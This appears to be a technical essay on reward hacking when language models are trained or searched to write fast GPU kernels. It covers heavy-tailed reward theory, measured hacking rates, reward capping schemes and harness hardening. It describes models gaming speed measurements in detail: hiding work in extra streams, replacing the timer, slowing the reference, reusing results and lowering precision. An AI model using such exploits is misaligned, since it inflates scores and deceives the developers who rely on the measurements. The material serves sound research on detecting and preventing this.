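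$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

A normal distribution fails this condition. A distribution in which the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^2$ meets it.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target mean reward, some policy exceeds it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. They construct this policy by making extreme rewards slightly more common. If the chance of a speedup above $s$ is $1/s^2$, one output in a million exceeds 1,000, and those outputs average 2,000. Raising their frequency to one in a hundred adds about 20 to the mean reward, at a divergence of 0.08. Raising the frequency of speedups above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds about 20, but at a divergence of only 0.00015. For comparison, turning a one-in-a-million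 exploit into the model's only answer takes a divergence of 13.8.

The policy therefore gets an enormous average reward while behaving almost exactly like the original model. If true values have a light tail, their average ends up no higher than the original model's. A light-tailed reward rules out such a large gain from so small a change in behavior, because a limited divergence then allows only a limited gain in average reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit.

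Kwa and colleagues prove two similar results for keeping only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually yields outputs no better than average. If the error is light-tailed and meets slightly stricter conditions, the true value of the kept outputs keeps growing as the threshold rises.

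They prove that such policies exist under a KL penalty, but don't claim that training will find them. They think it more likely that the reward and the divergence will both grow in an ordinary run. A fixed limit on the divergence worries them more, because making each exploit more extreme can then raise the reward without increasing the divergence.

The results about thresholds assume that measurement error is independent of a program's true value. Kernels probably violate this assumption in the harmful direction, because the largest false speedups come from worthless programs that skip the computation. Selecting the highest measured speedups could therefore give the user a program worse than an average sample. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when over-optimizing a measure is useless and strong when it is harmful,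 and proves that which one applies depends on the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and still finds an example of harmful over-optimization with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error.

Strictly speaking, measured speedups can't be heavy-tailed, because the clock's smallest step limits how large they can be. If that step is half a microsecond and the reference takes a millisecond, no single nonzero reading can give a speedup above 2,000. Language models have a similar limit because they have finitely many possible outputs, so Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

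Dividing by a runtime can produce such a distribution. If false readings are spread evenly over the runtimes close to zero, the chance of a speedup above $s$ falls only as $1/s$, more slowly than in the example. Honest programs have a minimum runtime, so they can't contribute to that tail. The tail's shape depends on how often a model writes programs that the clock misreads, and by how much. If every exploit has a measured speedup of about 18, the tail ends there and the theorem adds little, though the factor of 20 million still applies.

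Kwa and colleagues measured rewards from two learned reward models for chat. Those rewards looked mostly light-tailed, but that is little evidence about speedups. A pass/fail reward can't meet the condition even approximately, since its mean never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded reward prevents this particular failure, so capping the speedup would also prevent it.

### A hundred steps of search

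*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) tracks the gap between visible and real gains over a long search. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues gave three models, Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude-Opus-4.5, 43 GPU tasks adapted from KernelBench and 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, a collection of scheduling, packing and similar problems that call for good approximate solutions. In each run, an agent whose model weights stayed fixed proposed changes to a program, saw the resulting score and built on the most promising versions for 100 steps. The researchers ran every combination of model, task and agent setting three times.

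On the GPU tasks, the agent saw its kernel's speedup in isolation. The researchers also measured the throughput of a complete training workload using the kernel, which the agent never saw. They counted a run as reward hacking if the isolated kernel was faster than the reference but the full workload was not, or if the full workload failed. On ALE-Bench, the agent saw its score on a few test instances, while the researchers scored it on the full hidden set.

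By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs counted as reward hacking. With the plain agent, the kernel rates were 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini-3-Pro and 84.0% for Claude-Opus-4.5. On ALE-Bench the order was reversed, from 33.3% for Claude-Opus-4.5 to 55.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex.

The gap between visible and real success on the kernel tasks grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the search finds most of the legitimate gains in the early steps and then increasingly selects false ones. That fits the ranking argument, since the ranking still favors higher scores after honest improvements run out. They report the gap over time only for kernels, so it's unknown whether it widened in the same way on ALE-Bench.

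These rates can include honest kernels as well as cheating ones. If a kernel accounts for 1% of a workload's runtime, making it 20% faster speeds up the whole workload by only about 0.2%, which timing noise can hide. A kernel that works alone but breaks during training also counts, whether the cause is a shortcut or an ordinary bug. The study also doesn't compare speed rewards with pass/fail rewards, because both sets of tasks use graded scores.

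Zhao and colleagues also had the agent review its own history for signs of exploitation. On the kernel tasks, reviewing after every improvement in the visible score lowered the rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. Reviewing with a 15% chance after each step lowered it to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% didn't help. On ALE-Bench, reviewing after every improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

However, optimizing agents doesn't always increase hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent repeatedly rewrote its own supporting code, and versions were kept or discarded based on a numerical grade. On a subset of KernelBench, the reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% and then 32% for later versions. But the grade didn't include kernel tasks, so selection never rewarded a false speedup.

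A graded score can favour an exploit even when it comes from tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao et al., 2026) had agents write large programs and scored them by the share of visible tests passed. One agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. It later produced a lookup table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it. A strict pass/fail reward for the whole suite would have given both programs 0. Even under the graded score, a real compiler that passed every test would have beaten the table. But a speedup has no maximum, so an honest kernel can't reach a score that no exploit could beat.

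## Capping, compressing and grading the speed reward

Trainers can set a maximum on a speed reward by changing the formula that converts measured speedup into reward. The formulas below come from kernel-training projects, and each is applied to the earlier group of 16 programs: eight failures, seven honest solutions with a speedup of 1.2, and one exploit that the harness measures at 18. In that group, Kevin's uncapped reward gave the exploit an advantage of +3.82 and each honest solution −0.07.

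### A cap at three times the reference speed

In training Dr. Kernel, Liu and colleagues gave each program the reward

$$R = C + C \cdot \min\left(\frac{t_{\text{ref}}}{t_{\text{cand}}},\ 3\right)$$

where $C$ is 1 if the program passes the correctness check and 0 if it fails. A correct kernel that ties with the reference earns 2, and no kernel can earn more than 4. They chose a cap of 3 because language models rarely achieved larger speedups on these tasks.

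With this reward, the failures in the example get 0, the honest solutions 2.2 and the exploit 4. The mean is 1.21 and the standard deviation 1.28. GRPO's normalization then gives the failures an advantage of −0.94, the honest solutions +0.77 and the exploit +2.17. Training reinforces the honest solutions again, but it reinforces the exploit almost three times as strongly.

Dr. Kernel's own update rule doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the cap has a larger effect there. Without the cap, the exploit would get +18.0 and the honest solutions +0.05. With it, they get +2.97 and +1.05, and a false reading of 1,000 would have no more effect than one of 3.

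The cap also limits how much reward an exploit passes back to earlier rounds. Each of Dr. Kernel's attempts has three rounds, and a kernel receives the sum of its own reward and all later ones, with no discount. If two failed kernels come before an exploit with a measured speedup of 18, each of them receives 4 with the cap and 19 without it. If an attempt instead has three honest kernels that each earn a reward of 2.2, the first receives 6.6 and the second 4.4. With the cap, the failed kernels receive less than the honest kernels in the same rounds.

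### A squared logarithm

*AMDKernelVault* compresses the speedup before capping it. On top of 0.4 for compiling and 1.0 for correct output, a kernel with a speedup $s$ of at least 1 earns

$$r^{\text{perf}} = \min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right)$$

The term reaches its maximum at a speedup of 4, where $\log_2 s = 2$, so the highest possible total is 2.9.

The squared logarithm gives little reward for modest improvements. A kernel 20% faster than the reference gets a speed reward of 0.026, and one twice as fast gets 0.375. Going from twice to four times as fast adds 1.125. The curve is steepest at a speedup of about 2.7.

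In the 16-sample group, the eight failures earn 0.4 each if they all compile, each honest solution earns 1.43 and the exploit earns 2.9. *AMDKernelVault* subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.61, +0.42 and +1.89. The exploit gets 4.5 times as much reinforcement as an honest solution, compared with 2.8 times under Dr. Kernel's reward. The total reward has a lower maximum here, but honest solutions also earn almost nothing for being faster.

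Without the cap, this formula could still have the heavy tail that Kwa and colleagues warn about. Suppose the chance of a speedup above $s$ falls as $1/s$. The chance that $\ln s$ exceeds $x$ is then $e^{-x}$, which is light-tailed, so an unsquared logarithm would remove the heavy tail. Squaring the logarithm brings it back, because the chance that $(\ln s)^2$ exceeds $x$ is $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, which is heavy-tailed.

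*AMDKernelVault* includes a qualitative sensitivity analysis of these choices. It rates the effect of the cap as low and says the cap keeps noisy speedups above 15 from destabilizing late training, but it gives no results for other caps.

Two other choices mattered more in that analysis. One was giving credit for compiling, which raised the share of samples with a usable training signal from near zero to about 44%. When only 6% of programs succeed, about 61% of groups of eight contain no successes, so the model would learn nothing from those groups under a pass/fail reward. The other was leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which *AMDKernelVault* calls critical because training collapsed when the division was included. Leaving it out also removes GRPO's own limit on outliers, so the cap becomes the main safeguard against a false reading dominating an update.

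### Clipping in standard deviations

CUDA-L1 limits how many standard deviations a reward can lie from the mean. Li and colleagues compute

$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},\ -1.5,\ 1.5\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward distribution, and clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. GRPO then standardizes the results again within each group.

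The second standardization can undo most of the clipping. Suppose $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the 16-sample group. The first standardization gives −0.42 to the failures, −0.07 to the honest solutions and +3.82 to the exploit, and clipping lowers the exploit to 1.5. These 16 values have a mean of −0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.46. Standardizing them again raises the exploit to +3.60 and puts the honest solutions at +0.17 and the failures at −0.59.

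Li and colleagues don't say which samples they use to compute the mean and standard deviation, and the choice greatly affects the result. If they used a long record of groups like the clean one in the earlier example, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.75. After the first standardization, the honest solutions would then be at +1, the failures at −1 and the exploit at +23.4. After clipping and the second standardization, the exploit would be at +1.42 and the honest solutions at +0.93.

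CUDA-L1 justifies the limit of 1.5 by saying that a 1.5-fold speedup over PyTorch is already significant. But the limit is in standard deviations, so the speedup it corresponds to depends on the rewards. With Kevin's scores, that speedup would be about 1.6 for the clean record and about 8 for the group with the exploit, because the exploit inflates the standard deviation. CUDA-L1 also used a second model to inspect suspicious jumps in reward, so its overall results don't show how much the clipping contributed.

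### Fixed levels

*CUDA Agent* uses a milestone reward, which has a few fixed levels, each earned by beating a stated runtime. It has two runtimes to beat. One is ordinary PyTorch, which runs operations one after another in what is called eager mode. The other is `torch.compile`, PyTorch's optimizing compiler, which merges operations automatically and is usually harder to beat. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the kernel fails the correctness check} \\ 3 & \text{if it beats both eager PyTorch and torch.compile} \\ 2 & \text{if it beats only eager PyTorch} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

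Beating a baseline means cutting its runtime by more than 5%.

The honest solutions in the example run 1.2 times as fast as eager PyTorch, so they earn at least 2. If they also beat `torch.compile`, they earn 3, the same as the exploit, and the advantages match those from a pass/fail reward. The next table compares the rewards on the same group, standardizing each within the group to make them comparable. Of the reshaped rewards, only CUDA-L1's is standardized this way in practice.

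| Reward | Failures | Honest solutions | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin, uncapped | −0.42 | −0.07 | +3.82 |
| CUDA-L1, clipped within the group | −0.59 | +0.17 | +3.60 |
| AMDKernelVault | −0.87 | +0.60 | +2.72 |
| Dr. Kernel | −0.94 | +0.77 | +2.17 |
| CUDA Agent, honest solutions beat only eager PyTorch | −0.99 | +0.91 | +1.54 |
| CUDA Agent, honest solutions beat both | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

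*CUDA Agent* also reports the most direct comparison between a reshaped reward and a raw speedup. It trained one version of its model with the milestones and another with the runtime of `torch.compile` divided by the kernel's runtime, or −1 for an incorrect kernel. Both versions could test and revise their work over many turns, and the evaluation kept the best kernel from each attempt. These are the results on KernelBench's 250 tasks:

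| Result | Raw speedup | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct kernel | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than eager PyTorch | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than `torch.compile` | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Geometric mean speedup over eager PyTorch | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| Geometric mean speedup over `torch.compile` | 1.25 | 2.11 |

The two versions were almost equally good at writing correct kernels, so nearly all of the difference is in speed.

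The top milestone requires beating `torch.compile`, so training on the milestones should raise the share of kernels that beat it, and that share shows the largest gain. This similarity between reward and metric doesn't fully explain the higher average speedup, because the milestones give no extra reward once a kernel has cut both runtimes by more than 5%. Perhaps the changes needed to beat a good compiler, such as merging several operations into one kernel, often bring much larger gains once they work.

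The two rewards also differ in more than shape. The milestone reward adds eager PyTorch as a second baseline and scores a correct kernel at least two points above a failure. Under the raw reward, a correct kernel at a tenth of the compiler's speed scores only 1.1 points above a failure.

The ablation measured speed and correctness but not how often the two versions produced exploits, so steadier learning could explain its result even if neither version produced any.

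### A ceiling from the hardware

The caps of 3 and 4 are the same for every task, although tasks differ widely in how much they can be sped up. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures kernels against the hardware's limit, which engineers call the speed of light, or SOL. For each of the benchmark's 235 problems, taken from 124 AI models, a program estimates the shortest possible runtime from the number of arithmetic operations, the number of bytes to move and the GPU's peak rates. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a fixed baseline program and 1.0 if it reaches the limit.

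The matrix task from earlier shows how such a limit works. An H100 needs about 80 microseconds to fetch the inputs. The task also takes about 17 billion multiplications and additions, which need roughly 260 microseconds at the chip's ordinary 32-bit rate of 67 trillion operations per second. A kernel that uses this arithmetic therefore can't finish in less than roughly 260 microseconds, even if it fetches and computes at the same time. At lower precision, the chip's matrix units can do the arithmetic in less than 80 microseconds, so the time needed to fetch the inputs becomes the limit. The limit on speed therefore depends on which precision the task allows.

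A hardware limit can expose some exploits, not just reduce their reward. If the limit is correct, any measured runtime below it must be false, so the harness can reject it. But an exploit whose measured runtime is slightly above the limit would still score near 1.

The estimate can also be too strict if it is based on the number of operations in the reference program. The legitimate 64-fold speedup on KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task came from avoiding almost all of the reference's arithmetic, so a limit based on that arithmetic would wrongly rule it out as impossible.

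Lin and colleagues designed the SOL score for a benchmark, so their results don't show how a model trained to maximize it would behave. They ran an optimizing agent on all 235 problems, and its kernels had a median score of 0.732. Speedup was a less reliable measure than the SOL score of how much of the possible improvement a kernel had achieved. But the score's fixed ceiling didn't prevent reward hacking, and the checks flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions for it.

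### Bounded rewards in chat training

Better evidence that bounds reduce reward hacking comes from chat models. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, against a learned reward model. They separately measured its win rate, which is how often another language model preferred its answers to those of the starting model. Without a cap, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell. When they capped the reward, lower caps reduced the reward and improved the win rate.

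They also compared several ways of reshaping the reward. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length and come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of chat prompts. The starting model would score 50% by definition.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Standardized with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% |
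| Rescaled between the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer | 70.8% |

The sigmoid is Fu and colleagues' own method, Preference as Reward. It converts an answer's reward $r$ to $1/(1+e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of an answer from the starting model. An answer with $r = r_{\text{ref}}$ gets 0.5, and no answer can get more than 1.

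Clipping did as badly as not reshaping the reward. This is probably because the upper limit depends on a running mean, which rises as the model finds answers with higher rewards. The two methods that worked best kept the final reward between 0 and 1. These results are another reason to ask where CUDA-L1's mean and standard deviation come from, although its clipped values do stay within fixed limits.

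The shape of the reward curve mattered as well as its maximum. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off, because they found low rewards safer to optimize than high ones. A shifted sigmoid, which started almost flat and then rose steeply, produced lower win rates early and reward hacking later. AMDKernelVault's squared logarithm also starts almost flat, whereas the milestones give their full reward for small speedups and nothing extra for larger ones.

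These results may not carry over well to kernels, because they come from dialogue data and learned reward models. One of the four base models, Qwen3-4B-Base, also showed no clear collapse even with unbounded rewards. The sigmoid helped less under GRPO than under PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. Fu and colleagues think much of the harm from extreme rewards comes from making those predictions unstable. *CUDA Agent* uses PPO, so a steadier critic could account for part of its gain from milestones.

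### What the limits cost

Once a kernel's speedup reaches the cap, the model earns no more reward for making it faster. In *AMDKernelVault*, two correct kernels with speedups of 5.18 and 9.13 both earned the maximum reward of 2.9. Under Dr. Kernel's cap, the 64-fold speedup on the diagonal-matrix task would earn the same reward as a threefold one.

A cap hides more differences in speed as models improve. When Liu and colleagues evaluated GPT-5 on KernelBench's short sequences of operations, only 3.0% of its kernels were correct and at least twice as fast as PyTorch, so a cap of 3 would have affected very few of them. On the same tasks, *CUDA Agent* reports a geometric mean speedup of 3.27 over eager PyTorch, counting the best kernel from each attempt. A cap of 3 would hide many real differences between that model's kernels.

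Fixed reward levels make small timing errors matter more for kernels near a threshold. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1% of the baseline's runtime. A kernel that saves 4% will appear to save more than 5% about one time in six, and then earn a whole extra point under the milestones. With a raw speedup reward, the same error would change the reward by about 0.01. The 5% margin does help in a different case, though, because a kernel that only ties with the baseline will almost never be rewarded for beating it.

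### Lazy optimization

A speed reward can also be too weak at the low end of the scale. Liu and colleagues call it "lazy optimization" when a model writes a correct kernel that speeds up only a trivial part of a task. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left the rest to PyTorch. The kernel accounted for 0.014% of total GPU time, so even an infinitely fast version would have made no noticeable difference.

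The harness measures such a kernel correctly and the kernel computes the right answer, so it isn't an exploit. But it earns about 2.0 under Dr. Kernel's reward, while a kernel that makes the whole task 20% faster earns only 2.2. The cap doesn't cause this small gap, because it changes nothing below a speedup of 3. AMDKernelVault's curve would narrow the gap further, with rewards of 1.40 and 1.43, whereas the milestones would separate the two kernels by at least a full point.

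During training, the share of kernels at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training, because the software that generated the samples and the software that trained on them assigned slightly different probabilities to the same text. Discarding samples with a large mismatch made training steadier but didn't raise the plateau.

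They then used a profiler, a tool that records how long each part of a program runs, and added a third term to the reward:

$$R = C + C \cdot \min\left(\frac{t_{\text{ref}}}{t_{\text{cand}}},\ 3\right) + C \cdot \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{generated}}$ is the GPU time spent in kernels that the model wrote, and $T_{\text{total}}$ is the program's total GPU time. In a better solution that merged most of the operations, the model's kernels took up 86% of the GPU time. If that solution had a speedup of 1.2, it would earn 3.06 while the lazy kernel would still earn about 2.0, so the gap between them would grow from 0.2 to more than 1.

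A slow kernel takes up a larger share of the runtime, so the new term might seem to reward slowness. Suppose PyTorch takes a time $T_{\text{rest}}$ for the parts that the model didn't replace, and the total GPU time equals the measured runtime. Below the cap, the last two terms add up to

$$\frac{t_{\text{ref}}}{T_{\text{total}}} + \frac{T_{\text{total}} - T_{\text{rest}}}{T_{\text{total}}} = 1 + \frac{t_{\text{ref}} - T_{\text{rest}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

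As long as the remaining parts take less time than the whole reference did, slowing the model's own kernel lowers the reward.

However, replacing more of the program can raise the reward even when it makes the program slower. A correct solution that replaces everything and runs at half the reference's speed gets 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, which is more than the lazy kernel gets for matching the reference. For speedups around 1, the speedup term is about the same size as the term for replacing more of the program, although Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term dominates and prevents this problem. In practice, their model didn't replace everything it could. It tried to write its own convolutions, a standard operation in image models, but couldn't match Nvidia's library and concentrated on merging the other operations.

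Their second measure discards lazy samples before the update. If the model's kernels account for a share $\text{PR}$ of the GPU time, the sample stays in the training batch with probability

$$p = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{PR} - 0.3}{0.1},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Samples below 30% are always dropped, samples above 40% are always kept, and a sample at 35% has a 50% chance of being kept. A sharp cutoff at 30% worked less well than this gradual cutoff but better than using neither profiling measure.

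According to Liu and colleagues, the two measures together substantially raised the share of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. On the short sequences, their 8-billion-parameter model's share rose from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% afterwards. The profiling measures account for only part of that gain, which comes from the whole training process, including several rounds of feedback. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 25.6%, close to Claude-4.5-Sonnet's 26.7%.

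### Exploits that still come first

Among programs that pass the correctness check, the formulas that depend only on speed never give a faster reading a lower reward, so an exploit with the highest measured speedup still gets the highest reward or ties for it. Dr. Kernel's profiling term can change the order because it adds up to 1 point for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. In the 16-sample group, however, the honest solutions could earn at most 3.2 with that term, and the exploit would still earn at least 4.

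When a developer keeps the best of many samples, capping the speed reward helps only if legitimate kernels reach the cap and tie with the exploit. If none do, and 1% of samples are exploits, the best of 64 samples is still an exploit 47% of the time.

The size of the exploit's remaining lead also matters in training. Under Dr. Kernel's cap, the exploit in the example earns 1.8 more than an honest solution. With a KL penalty of weight β = 1, the best policy multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(1.8), or about 6, instead of 20 million. At β = 0.1, the factor is 66 million. *AMDKernelVault* uses β = 0.01, and the exploit's lead of 1.47 under its reward gives a factor of about $10^{64}$. Actual training stops long before reaching this optimum, but a bounded lead can still be large compared with the penalty. The factor falls to 1 only when honest solutions earn as much as the exploit.

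Dr. Kernel's training shows that a cap may not be enough. Its harness marks a program as incorrect if it never runs a Triton kernel, which catches models that write a kernel and then skip it. When Liu and colleagues switched this check off but kept the cap, performance stopped improving after about 50 steps. With both in place, exploits fell during training from about 20% to 3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's kernels on the short sequences.

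Reshaping the reward doesn't correct the measurement, either. In the example, the harness still records an 18x speedup for the exploit, even though the program may be no faster than the reference. A developer who later chooses kernels by their recorded speedups would see the full 18x.

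## A runtime is a measurement, not a property of the program

A test for the matrix task can consist of two input matrices and the 65,536 numbers in the correct result. Whoever writes the test can compute those numbers before any candidate program exists, and they are the same on every computer apart from small rounding differences. Nobody can write down a candidate's correct runtime in advance, so the harness has to run the program and time it. The measured time depends on the GPU, what else the GPU has been running, the timer, and when the clock stops.

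CUDA-L1's results show how much the machine matters. Li and colleagues trained the model on one type of GPU, Nvidia's A100, and then timed its programs for the 250 KernelBench tasks on four others as well:

| GPU | Mean speedup | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.12 | 1.42 |
| H100 | 3.85 | 1.32 |
| L40 | 3.13 | 1.31 |
| RTX 3090 | 2.51 | 1.18 |
| H20 | 2.38 | 1.34 |

The H100 has the highest mean and the A100 the highest median, so it isn't clear which GPU the programs suit best. The baseline matters too. On the A100, 226 of the 250 programs beat ordinary PyTorch by more than 1%, 203 beat `torch.compile`, and 147 of 229 beat versions of the reference that use CUDA Graphs, a feature that launches a recorded sequence of kernels at once. The programs were the same in all three comparisons. Updating a baseline's software can also change its runtime, so *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues,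 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, ties each baseline runtime to the software release that produced it.

Outputs are also easier to protect than runtimes. A harness can save an output and check it on another computer after the candidate program has stopped. It can only measure a runtime while the candidate is running, and the timer often runs in the same process as the candidate, where they share memory and the candidate can alter the timer. Many pass/fail harnesses also leave their tests where the candidate can tamper with them, but their designers can move the comparison elsewhere, whereas a timer has to stay connected to the running program.

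### Four assumptions behind a speedup

A measured speedup is accurate only if all the program's work falls inside the timed interval, the timer has not been tampered with, the baseline is fair, and every run does the work from scratch. Models have found ways to violate each of these conditions.

The timed interval is easy to get wrong because the CPU doesn't wait for the GPU to finish. It places kernels in a queue, called a stream, and continues. To time a program, a harness puts start and end markers in the stream, and the GPU records when it reaches each one. Work in a different stream doesn't delay the end marker. While building SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues saw agents hide work in extra streams and in background threads. Other agents returned a placeholder that looked like a result but computed nothing until the correctness check read it, after timing had ended.

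One reported case could easily have been an honest mistake. A program recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay them with less overhead, but it recorded one stream while the kernel ran in another. The first pass computed the right answer and left it in memory, where the correctness check found it. The harness timed the replays, which did nothing. An accidental error like this would earn as large a reward as a deliberate exploit.

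The clock is often an ordinary function that other code in the process can replace. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents attack and then repair KernelBench's harness, which took the time from a standard Python function. A candidate can replace that function with one that always returns zero, so every run appears to take no time and the measured speedup is infinite, however slow the kernel is.

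A program can also raise its speedup by slowing the reference. On a task that averages blocks of numbers, one of the attacking agents noticed that the reference's runtime was the numerator of the score. It found the reference program in the process's memory and made it do useless matrix multiplications before each timed run. The harness reported a speedup of 93,862.

A subtler version involves TF32, a setting that lets the GPU multiply matrices faster at lower precision. The candidate turns TF32 on for itself and off when it finishes, so a reference that runs afterwards runs without it. According to Zhong and colleagues, at least nine of ten sampled single-operation results in *CUDA Agent*'s public archive match this pattern. Some of the speedups *CUDA Agent* reports may therefore come from a slowed baseline. This could also affect its comparison of milestones with raw speedup, although it's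 unclear whether the archived results include the raw-speedup version.

Harnesses run a candidate many times to average out noise, so later runs can reuse work or data from earlier ones. A program can compute the answer once, store it and return the stored copy in every later run, if the correctness check lets that pass. Even a program that does the full computation every time may run faster when repeated, because the GPU keeps recently used data in a small, fast cache. SOL-ExecBench's harness therefore overwrites 256 MB of GPU memory before each timed run to clear the cache, and gives the program fresh copies of its inputs at new memory addresses.

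### How CUDA-L1 moved work off the clock

KernelBench's harness put both timing markers in the GPU's main stream. During CUDA-L1's early training, the model began to write programs that created additional streams and ran their computation there. This left little or no work in the main stream, so the GPU reached the end marker almost immediately. The harness waited for all streams to finish only after it had recorded the end time. The work in the other streams still finished, so the programs could produce correct outputs while appearing much faster than they were.

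In the earlier example, 82 of the 250 programs used this trick, which led to the measured speedup of 18. Li and colleagues describe that speedup as entirely artificial, since the real speed of the computation hadn't changed. If 18 is the mean over all 250 programs, and the other 168 averaged about 3, as the final model's programs did, then the 82 must have averaged nearly 50.

A correctness check that compares outputs couldn't have caught these programs, because their outputs were right. Li and colleagues write that finding such exploits often takes careful human inspection. They also concluded that changing the prompt was not enough to prevent this one and that the harness had to change. In their repaired harness, the GPU records the end time only after the main stream has waited for every stream the program created.

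The repair closed only that loophole. GitHub users outside the project later pointed out that a program could return a placeholder and postpone the computation until the correctness check. Li and colleagues then added checks that the output is a standard PyTorch array, on the right device, with memory allocated to it. They could close each loophole only after someone had found it.

### What the harnesses caught

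Lin and colleagues also sorted by type the 14.5% of SOL-ExecBench submissions that they flagged, 589 in all. Run-time checks and a language model that read the code had caught them:

| Type of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing or other critical functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work in an untimed stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reused results | 67 | 1.6% |
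| Other types | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row covers background threads, another way of running work in parallel, and programs that skip the computation after passing the check once. It assumes that each flagged submission appears under only one type.

Replaced functions and untimed streams make up 234 of the 589 exploits, or about 40%. The largest type, lowered precision, doesn't interfere with the clock. Those programs do run faster, but only by computing a less accurate answer that still passes the correctness check. A perfect timer would therefore have left more than half of the exploits in place. The counts include only exploits that the checks and the model recognized, so the true number could be higher.

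The hacker-fixer study counts kinds of exploit instead of submissions. It sorts 15 KernelBench exploits that other teams had reported into three groups. Eleven attack the evaluation, three use statistical regularities in a task's inputs, and one skips operations that have no effect on the output, which is arguably a legitimate optimization.

The group of eleven mixes timing with correctness. Six of its members break one of the four assumptions:

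| Assumption | Known exploits that break it |
|---|---|
| All work falls inside the timed interval | Extra streams; placeholders that compute later; background threads or processes |
| The clock is intact | Replaced timing functions |
| The baseline is fair | Switching TF32 off before the reference runs |
| Each run does the work afresh | Stored results |

Four of the other five tricks get a wrong or incomplete computation past the output check by overwriting the inputs, reading the reference's answer from leftover memory, shrinking the problem, or lowering the precision. The fifth calls the original PyTorch operation, which gives no speedup unless the program combines it with another trick.

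This list includes only exploits that people noticed and described in published reports, so it doesn't show how often each one occurs. It still suggests that scoring speed adds ways to earn a false reward, such as slowing the reference or hiding work from the timer, that don't exist when only outputs are scored.

### Why honest programs are hard to time

Even without exploits, repeated timings of the same program can differ noticeably. Li and colleagues judged the variation they saw large enough to harm training, and they built an elaborate procedure to reduce it.

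Each candidate gets a GPU to itself, because sharing makes runtimes vary more even when the GPU looks mostly idle. The harness runs the reference and the candidate in pairs, in random order, since whichever runs later tends to benefit from a warm cache. It repeats this for 30 minutes, which gives tens of thousands to a million rounds, depending on how long the kernel takes. It divides the speedups into seven batches and averages each batch. If the variance among the seven averages exceeds 0.005, a standard deviation of about 0.07, it discards the evaluation. Otherwise the reward is the median of the seven averages, rounded towards 1, so that 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00.

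Timing a group of 16 candidates for 30 minutes each takes eight GPU-hours, while KernelBench's 100 runs of a 1-millisecond kernel take a tenth of a second. Checking outputs takes some time too, but once an output is found to be correct, running the program for half an hour adds nothing to that result.

Occasional false large speedups remained, which Li and colleagues attributed to "GPU turbulence". To catch them, the harness times the program again on a second GPU of the same type if a speedup is above 3 or more than twice the previous best. It accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

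Other projects control the machine more tightly. SOL-ExecBench locks the GPU's clock frequency so that the chip doesn't speed up or slow down between runs. Gao and colleagues first run a heavy computation to bring the chip to the frequency it can sustain, and they clear the cache between timed runs.

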